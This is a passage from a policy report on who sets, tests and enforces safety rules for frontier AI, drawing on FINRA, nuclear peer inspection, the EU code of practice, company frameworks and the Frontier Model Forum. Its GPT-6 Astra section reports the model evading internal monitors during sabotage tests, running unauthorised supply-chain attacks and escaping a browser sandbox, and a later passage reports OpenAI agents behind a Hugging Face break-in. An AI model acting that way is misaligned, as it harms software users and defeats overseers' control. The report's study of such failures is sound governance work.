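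FINRA does punish its members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time. FINRA's record also includes serious failures, some of which began under its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market while it policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994, before the NASD had acted, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found from public data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its own market, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

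A later failure involved uncertain jurisdiction. Allen Stanford sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, partly through a US brokerage that belonged to the NASD. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that, between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had warned it or the NASD of a possible fraud. Staff doubted that they had authority over products from an offshore bank. An AI authority could face the same doubt if a member trained a model in one country and released it through a partner in another.

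A public supervisor may still fail to act. The SEC received detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff for years before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and had been worried about Credit Suisse for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

American courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private AI authority with legal power to block a release might face a similar challenge. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI avoids this problem only because it would lack the government backing that gives FINRA its power.

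### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from rival companies inspects each plant, and INPO grades it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. The power to close a plant belongs to the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not to INPO.

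The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The operators also have a strong common interest in each other's safety, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

US nuclear safety improved a great deal after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. We can't credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with all of this, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same period and plants had a financial reason to avoid unexpected shutdowns.

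INPO's inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes they wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severe assessment of the company, and senior executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's peer pressure depends on the NRC's power in the background.

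Both bodies can miss the same serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had grown for years while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. Operators speak more openly to inspectors who keep their findings confidential, but outsiders then can't tell whether the inspectors are strict.

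AI developers would find INPO harder to copy than FINRA's rulebook. In 1979 most US nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. A frontier developer that shares a good safety method may help a direct rival. For a body like INPO to work in AI, developers would also need to fear expulsion from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business. An expelled developer would then lose business as well as its reputation.

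### Codes, standards and licensed private regulators

In the EU, public and private bodies share most of the jobs. Experts draft the AI Act's code of practice with companies and other interested groups. Developers that sign the code test their models, usually with some outside evaluation, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine developers that break the law.

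This leaves technical detail to people who understand it and punishment to public authorities. The weak point is the risk limit. The Act doesn't say how much risk is too much, so developers have to define much of that themselves. Two developers could therefore follow the same code and accept different levels of danger. Ansari cites Carey, who similarly argues that the Act leaves private companies to define the most important risks.

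In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market in regulation. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of harm, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government measured their results and withdrew the licences of those that fell short.

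Private regulators could pay the salaries specialists command and change a test without waiting for a legislature. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI includes regulatory markets among its options.

But developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest rating. Many top-rated securities later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lax regulators by measuring outcomes, which works for common harms such as fraud. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so a lax regulator could meet its target every year until one happened. There are also few frontier developers, and a regulator with only two or three clients would lose much of its income if one left.

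| Job | Self-regulation | FINRA's model | EU method | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the risk limit | Developer | Industry body, with public approval | Law in general terms, developer in detail | Government |
| Write the test method | Developer | Industry body | Experts, standards bodies and developer | Private regulator |
| Run the test | Developer | Industry body's examiners | Developer and outside evaluators | Private regulator |
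| See the results | Developer | Industry body and public regulator | Developer and AI Office | Private regulator and government |
| Decide on release | Developer | Developer, unless a rule requires approval | Developer, though the Commission can intervene | Developer, within its regulator's rules |
| Receive incident reports | Developer | Industry body | AI Office | Private regulator and government |
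| Punish breaches | Nobody outside | Industry body, with appeal to the public regulator | Commission | Private regulator, which can lose its own licence |

(FINRA doesn't license AI models, so its column shows how the same division of work would apply to them.)

### Several centres of control

None of these arrangements covers everyone involved. A model may come from a US developer, run in another company's data centre and cause harm in another country. Scholars call a system with several partly independent centres of authority polycentric governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour this approach for AI because each centre can act without waiting for the rest. A legislature can attach conditions to military spending, a pension fund can refuse to invest, and a hospital can refuse to buy a model that nobody outside the developer has checked.

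Ansari's ratings also support combining different kinds of governance. None of his 20 measures is central under all four kinds, and only one is central under three. National law is strong on enforcement, agreements between countries are better suited to checking claims across borders, and cloud platforms can control the models that run on their machines.

Overlap also catches mistakes. Suppose that three bodies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and that any one of them can stop its release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8%. But if all three rely on the same test data from the developer, they will tend to miss the same models, and the chance could be close to 20%. Extra bodies help most when they have their own access to the model and their own methods. They also block more safe models by mistake. If each body independently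 blocks 5% of safe models, the three together block about 14%.

The main objection to dividing authority among several bodies is that each may leave the decision to another. Allen Stanford's fraud shows how this can happen. Examiners at the Texas office of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had suspected since 1997 that he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays the earlier ones. The NASD, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, received its own warnings a few years later. Neither regulator stopped him until 2009.

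Rosenbacke and colleagues answer this objection by requiring a named person for every important decision. A written record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. They compare this with a rocket launch, where the controller at each station must say "go" and a single "no-go" halts the launch. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract would bind only the companies that sign it, and that lasting supervision needs a law.

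Naming who is responsible for a decision solves only part of the problem, because that person can still lack the power to stop a release. Having more than one body do the testing is useful, because a second opinion helps even if it comes from a body without the power to act. For release decisions and incident reports, one body should have a clear duty to act, and others should be free to raise an alarm.

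### Who did each job for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the jobs were divided in practice, because it was the first model the company judged to have reached the highest cyber danger level in its safety framework.

**Setting the threshold.** OpenAI itself set the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach this level in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" require judgement, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

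**Writing and running the tests.** On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in later tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

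Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also tested Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. OpenAI thus judged Astra somewhat more harshly than Irregular did, which suggests that OpenAI did not interpret the threshold loosely to keep Astra below it.

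OpenAI published its main safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September, the day the rollout began. The report includes unwelcome findings, including that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. But the public had no time to respond before customers started using the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own post on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. It found that Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people then install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this may have been public earlier, since Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply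 Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discusses the institute's evaluation alongside results from the system card.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company gave both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The two sets of results can both be right, because the simulations differed and the institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. The institute had tested a pre-release version, so if its full findings had been required before release, whoever made the decision could have seen both sets of results.

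OpenAI made the release decision. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the rollout, but the company used that time to strengthen its protections, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI reports incidents to California, where state law makes the company's published framework enforceable through penalties. The state can't use that law to replace OpenAI's limit with a stricter one.

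OpenAI did not need any public authority's permission to release Astra. Pre-release testing in Britain was voluntary, and neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act required approval before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, but a company can release a model first and wait for the Commission to act. The clearest power to refuse belonged to a safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

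Belfield (2024) calls the missing power "release gate regulation" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A regulator would review independent tests before deciding whether to authorise the model, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards if the results were poor. Belfield would also let regulators approve the largest training runs in advance. That would matter for a model like Astra, whose developer needed stronger controls on its own use of the model well before customers had access.

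## Writing common safety rules: company policies, codes and technical standards

OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the limit it applied to GPT-6 Astra. A body that wants to hold several developers to one limit has to write a more exact rule and decide what a careful developer should do when a less careful one goes ahead.

### The parts of a safety rule

A workable rule needs a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a person who decides, and a list of exceptions. The example below is a rule about cyberattacks, with illustrative numbers.

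| Part | Specimen rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can break into at least 3 of 10 fully updated computer systems when told only to do so | Staff argue about the danger after they know what a delay will cost |
| Test | An outside evaluator chooses the systems, switches off the model's filters and gives it five days on each | A half-hearted test finds nothing |
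| Required safeguard | No customer gets access until a separate team has spent 200 hours trying to get past the filters and failed | Crossing the threshold has no consequence |
| Person who decides | The head of safety signs the release and can't delegate the decision | Everyone assumes that someone else approved it |
| Exceptions | Up to 50 security researchers may use the model earlier, for 30 days, under supervision | Staff invent exceptions when they need them |

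OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has most of these parts. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help creating a known threat. Staff begin with automated tests and can add slower work such as laboratory studies. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a criminal might get around the refusals. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the higher "Critical" level also need them during development.

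At OpenAI, the person who decides is less independent than in the specimen. A Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders makes recommendations, but top management can reject them, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, so a drafter who wants every decision reviewed should write "must".

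Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves away from fixed lists of safeguards and asks instead for a "strong argument" that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic explains that lists had proved too rigid, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. An argument can keep up with new technology, but it needs a competent judge who doesn't work for the developer, whereas an outsider can check a list quickly.

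### Adding a clause about rivals

Suppose the drafter of the specimen rule adds a sentence: "If another developer releases a model above the threshold without an equivalent safeguard, the head of safety may shorten the 200-hour test." Preparing and running the test takes eight weeks, and a rival releases its model after three. The careful developer would lose five weeks of sales under the original rule, but with the added sentence it could release almost at once.

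A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks equivalent ones does not make the company's own model less dangerous. The company used to stop at a set level of danger, but now it stops there only if everyone else does. The least careful developer can therefore weaken the safeguards of every company with such a clause. The head of safety also has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are "equivalent", usually without seeing them, while working for a company that gains if they are not.

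There is still a reasonable case for the rival clause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race. With a rival clause, a company announces that response in advance, so a competitor knows that it would not gain much of a lead by cutting its safeguards. This deters a competitor only if it can be sure the clause will take effect, and using the clause exposes the public to two poorly protected models instead of one.

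### Anthropic's change of policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system show that not even people backed by a powerful state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its development work and published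 reports on risk, but it does not promise a particular level of safety.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

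An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes promises about its rivals. Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
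| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the most likely case, in which several developers are nearly tied and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. A clear lead would be unusual because, according to Amodei, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

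Version 3.1 of the policy makes explicit that Anthropic can still choose to wait (Anthropic, 2026). It did so in November, when it delayed training its next model although no incident had forced it to. But it still does less alone than it asks of all developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

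Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with published goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it reports on its progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. A goal with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a "strong argument", although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

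The argument over the change is partly about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose writer takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the writer accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause. In the discussion under the post, a critic replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy openly, and calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". The critic is right that the change matters, because a general warning that a promise may lapse doesn't tell employees or governments when to stop relying on it.

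In Gan's baseline case, rivals don't speed up when one lab slows down, so a lone pause has little effect but does no harm. But Gan assumes identical labs, while Anthropic claims that the world would lose an unusually careful developer if it paused. Whether that loss would make the world less safe depends on how much better Anthropic's safety work is than its rivals', which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

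### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's provision, added in April 2025, allows it to lower its safety requirements in an area if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is that such a release could increase the danger to the world so much that its own safeguards would do less to reduce it.

OpenAI must "rigorously" confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

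OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when the company can't find out what a rival has done. In that case OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't take effect, because it requires clear evidence about competitors. Such doubt will be common, since rivals keep most of their safety work private.

The clause's weak point is its condition about overall risk. For example, a careless rival's release might raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at a second company might add another half a percentage point. That increase is small compared with the rival's, but if five companies each accepted it for that reason, together they would add 2.5 points, two and a half times the original risk. OpenAI's advisers also consider other companies' releases when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's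 behaviour can influence a decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

If a drafter has to accept a clause that lets a company relax a safeguard in response to a rival, the drafter can limit the damage. The clause should require an outside evaluator to confirm what the rival has done. It should also name the safeguard, set a minimum that applies whatever anyone else does, and expire after a fixed period. The company should have to notify a regulator before relaxing the safeguard, since the regulator may be able to stop the rival instead.

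### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

A company policy can influence rivals without binding them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, and that racing to build powerful AI in order to set an example also encourages others to race.

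Developers copy one another's safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. But imitation can also spread loopholes. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had policies that depended on their rivals' conduct.

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, but DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, did not.

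Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to identify the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below that point. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. That promise has no exception for when a rival is careless, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are hard to reconcile with it.

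The commitments gave frontier developers in several countries a common outline for their rules. But each company chose its own thresholds and tests, and no official body was responsible for judging whether they were good enough. The commitments were not legally binding, so a company that broke them risked only its reputation.

### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice covers many of the same topics, but a public authority reads the results. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline. The chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

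A developer that signs must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached or will reach this level. It must then give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable levels of risk and leaves a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report on the model.

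Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while specialists are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering evaluators unattractive terms. The AI Office would need to know whom the developer approached and what it offered.

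By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

Signing the code changes how the Commission checks a developer's compliance with the Act, but not the developer's duties under it. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, while Meta, which hasn't signed, can expect more requests for information about its own methods. Signing doesn't protect a company that ignores the code, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

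The code is much firmer than the Seoul commitments about deadlines, documents and outside testing, but developers still largely set their own limits. The AI Office can challenge a limit that is too lax, though it has no common number to compare it with.

### How technical standards are made

International standards come from ISO and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC. Their joint committee on AI is SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which nominate experts to write the drafts. The experts revise a draft until they broadly agree, and then the national bodies vote. A draft passes this stage if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

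The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An accredited auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025.

Compared with the specimen rule, ISO/IEC 42001 is good at establishing who decides, but it has no capability threshold and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. This is understandable because any organisation that uses AI can apply the standard, including a hospital or a bank. A frontier developer could be certified and still release a dangerous model, as long as it had followed its own procedures.

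CEN and CENELEC set up the European committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It works on standards that the Commission requested to support the AI Act. After public comment and a vote by national bodies, the Commission checks that a standard fits the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies that follow the standard then receive a presumption of conformity. For example, if a standard sets out how to test hiring software for accuracy, authorities must assume that a company that follows it has met the Act's accuracy requirement, unless they have evidence that it hasn't. The code of practice does not provide this presumption, so following a standard would benefit a developer more than signing the code.

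The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but most were still drafts then. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shortcuts, such as skipping the final vote on a draft already approved at the public comment stage. Their new target for the main standards was the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties that the standards support, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

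The work was delayed partly because the experts started before lawmakers had agreed on the final Act, and had to redraft as it changed. JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard is mainly about how an organisation manages its own risks and objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. Existing product standards gave little guidance on questions such as how much discrimination is acceptable in software that ranks job applicants. Most of the experts also have other jobs, and it takes time for so many people to agree.

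The Commission's 2023 request for these standards covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education, but not the duties of companies that make frontier models. The standards will therefore not replace the safety chapter of the code, even when they are complete.

### Signs that a rule is failing

If a developer's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is too vague. Anthropic came close to this point in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but conceded that this was increasingly hard to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy introduced a new test based on whether a model could double the rate of AI progress. Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in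 April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

A numerical limit can remove this kind of ambiguity and still measure the wrong thing. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards that would apply at set capability levels. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to base those levels partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in practice without reaching a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

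Rules also go out of date. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model, and the company promised to halt development until it had specified them. It expected to update the document before any model got that far. But *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that in August 2026, after warning that Astra might be Critical, the company was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI then described the safeguards in the same post that confirmed Astra's level. The promise to halt helped by giving OpenAI a reason to slow down, but a company that writes its safeguards after seeing the model can choose ones that the model already meets.

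Lawmakers have the same difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent that plans its own work and picks up new tools can become riskier even if the underlying model doesn't change.

Frequent revision keeps rules current, but it also lets developers loosen inconvenient ones. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, whereas ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said that many users getting past the safeguards posed a greater threat than theft by a few employees. That may be correct, but a change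 so close to a release deserves outside review before it takes effect.

A committee's membership can also be a warning sign of industry influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Employers usually pay for an expert's time and travel, so a large company can attend every meeting while a small charity can't. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

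Industry experts know a great deal about how to test the systems they build, so their majority on a committee doesn't prove that a standard is weak. The text of the standard is better evidence. A critic should ask whether the largest companies on the committee would have to change anything to comply, and whether a company could meet the requirements by keeping good records about a dangerous model. Governments can make the committee more balanced by paying independent experts to attend. They can also set the risk limit themselves and leave the testing method to the committee.

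## Setting up an industry association for frontier developers

A frontier developer may need to warn its rivals about a new attack the same day, and an industry association gives it a way to do that. International standards are too slow for this because they usually take about three years to develop. Frontier developers have had an association since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, which shares information and publishes advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would also set rules.

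### What developers can do together

A criminal can split a malicious program into harmless-looking parts and ask a different company's model to write each one. If one company bans him, he can open an account with another the same day. Each developer sees too little to recognise the plan, but they may spot it if they share what they have seen.

Banks already exchange warnings about hackers, and AI developers can use a similar procedure. A security team that finds a way past its own model's filters sends the details to named staff at the other companies, with a label stating who may read them. The recipients try the attack on their own models, fix any weakness and reply with what they found. The association can later publish a general description. The sender should leave out customers' names, prices and product plans, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell one another.

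Members can also agree on how to measure a model. OpenAI wants to use perplexity scores to set common capability limits, but these scores are hard to compare, partly because they are usually averaged per piece of text and developers split text into pieces of different sizes. An association could keep one secret set of texts and score every model on it per character. Developers also have no agreed test for whether people can still monitor a model. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to concentrate on this question at the first of its proposed limits.

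Developers could also agree on standards too early. If they all adopt the same poor test, they will all miss any danger it fails to detect. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should do it.

Shared research is easier to justify. Suppose a study of how to monitor AI agents would cost $6 million and be worth $2 million to each of six developers. None of them would fund it alone, but if they split the bill, each pays $1 million for research worth $2 million to it. If the association publishes the results, companies outside it benefit without paying. Members may resent this, but it makes those companies' models safer.

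Finally, an association can speak to governments for several companies at once. Officials get one technical answer instead of one from each company, but that answer will tend to be limited to what the least willing member could accept.

### Firms that stay outside

An association has no power over a company that doesn't join. If five members agree to a four-week safety test, a sixth developer can skip it and release its model four weeks earlier. The members then have to accept the lost sales or shorten the test.

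Although his company is helping to plan the new authority, Amodei argued on 30 November 2026 that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Elbalad News' *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he concluded only a law can make every company comply. A voluntary body can still be worth having in the meantime, because its members can start without waiting for a legislature.

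Members have some indirect influence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI companies and could refuse customers that ignore the association's rules. That would be effective, but it would let a developer's competitors decide whether it can train a model. A government department or an insurer could set the same condition with less of a conflict of interest.

### The Frontier Model Forum

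Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to July 2026, records no new members after that. At the launch, the founders required any company joining to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to the Forum's joint work. The safety requirement protects the Forum's reputation, but it also keeps out careless developers, who most need its advice.

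The member companies pay for the Forum. Its AI Safety Fund, which supports outside researchers, began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists. Anthropic alone has since committed about 40,000 times as much to renting chips and servers. Developers also pay for safety research by their own staff, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, the fund is too small to support much large-scale testing.

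In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and dangerous new capabilities. A progress update on threats and vulnerabilities followed in February 2026. To judge whether the exchange works, an outsider would need to know how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, and how often a warning led another company to change something.

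Companies have more reason to share some kinds of information than others. A week after the progress update, the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a rival model's answers without permission. Developers lose sales to such copies, so they gain by warning one another. But a company that reports a dangerous new capability shows rivals how advanced its unreleased model is, and one that reports an escape by its own agents may lose customers. An association that relies on voluntary reporting will probably hear much more about outside attackers than about its members' own mistakes.

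Between April 2025 and February 2026 the Forum also published five technical reports, on testing for dangerous capabilities, choosing thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and managing advanced cyber risks. They cover most of what a safety framework has to include, and a new developer could use them to draft one. None of them is about who should decide on a release.

The Forum's advice is not binding, and the Forum has no inspectors to check whether members follow it. It published a brief on incident reporting and response in May 2026 and another on security practices for AI agents on 3 June. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and OpenAI, a founding member, was slow to notice that its own agents were responsible. We can't tell from this whether the advice was poor or OpenAI had ignored it, but an association with inspectors could have found out.

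### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

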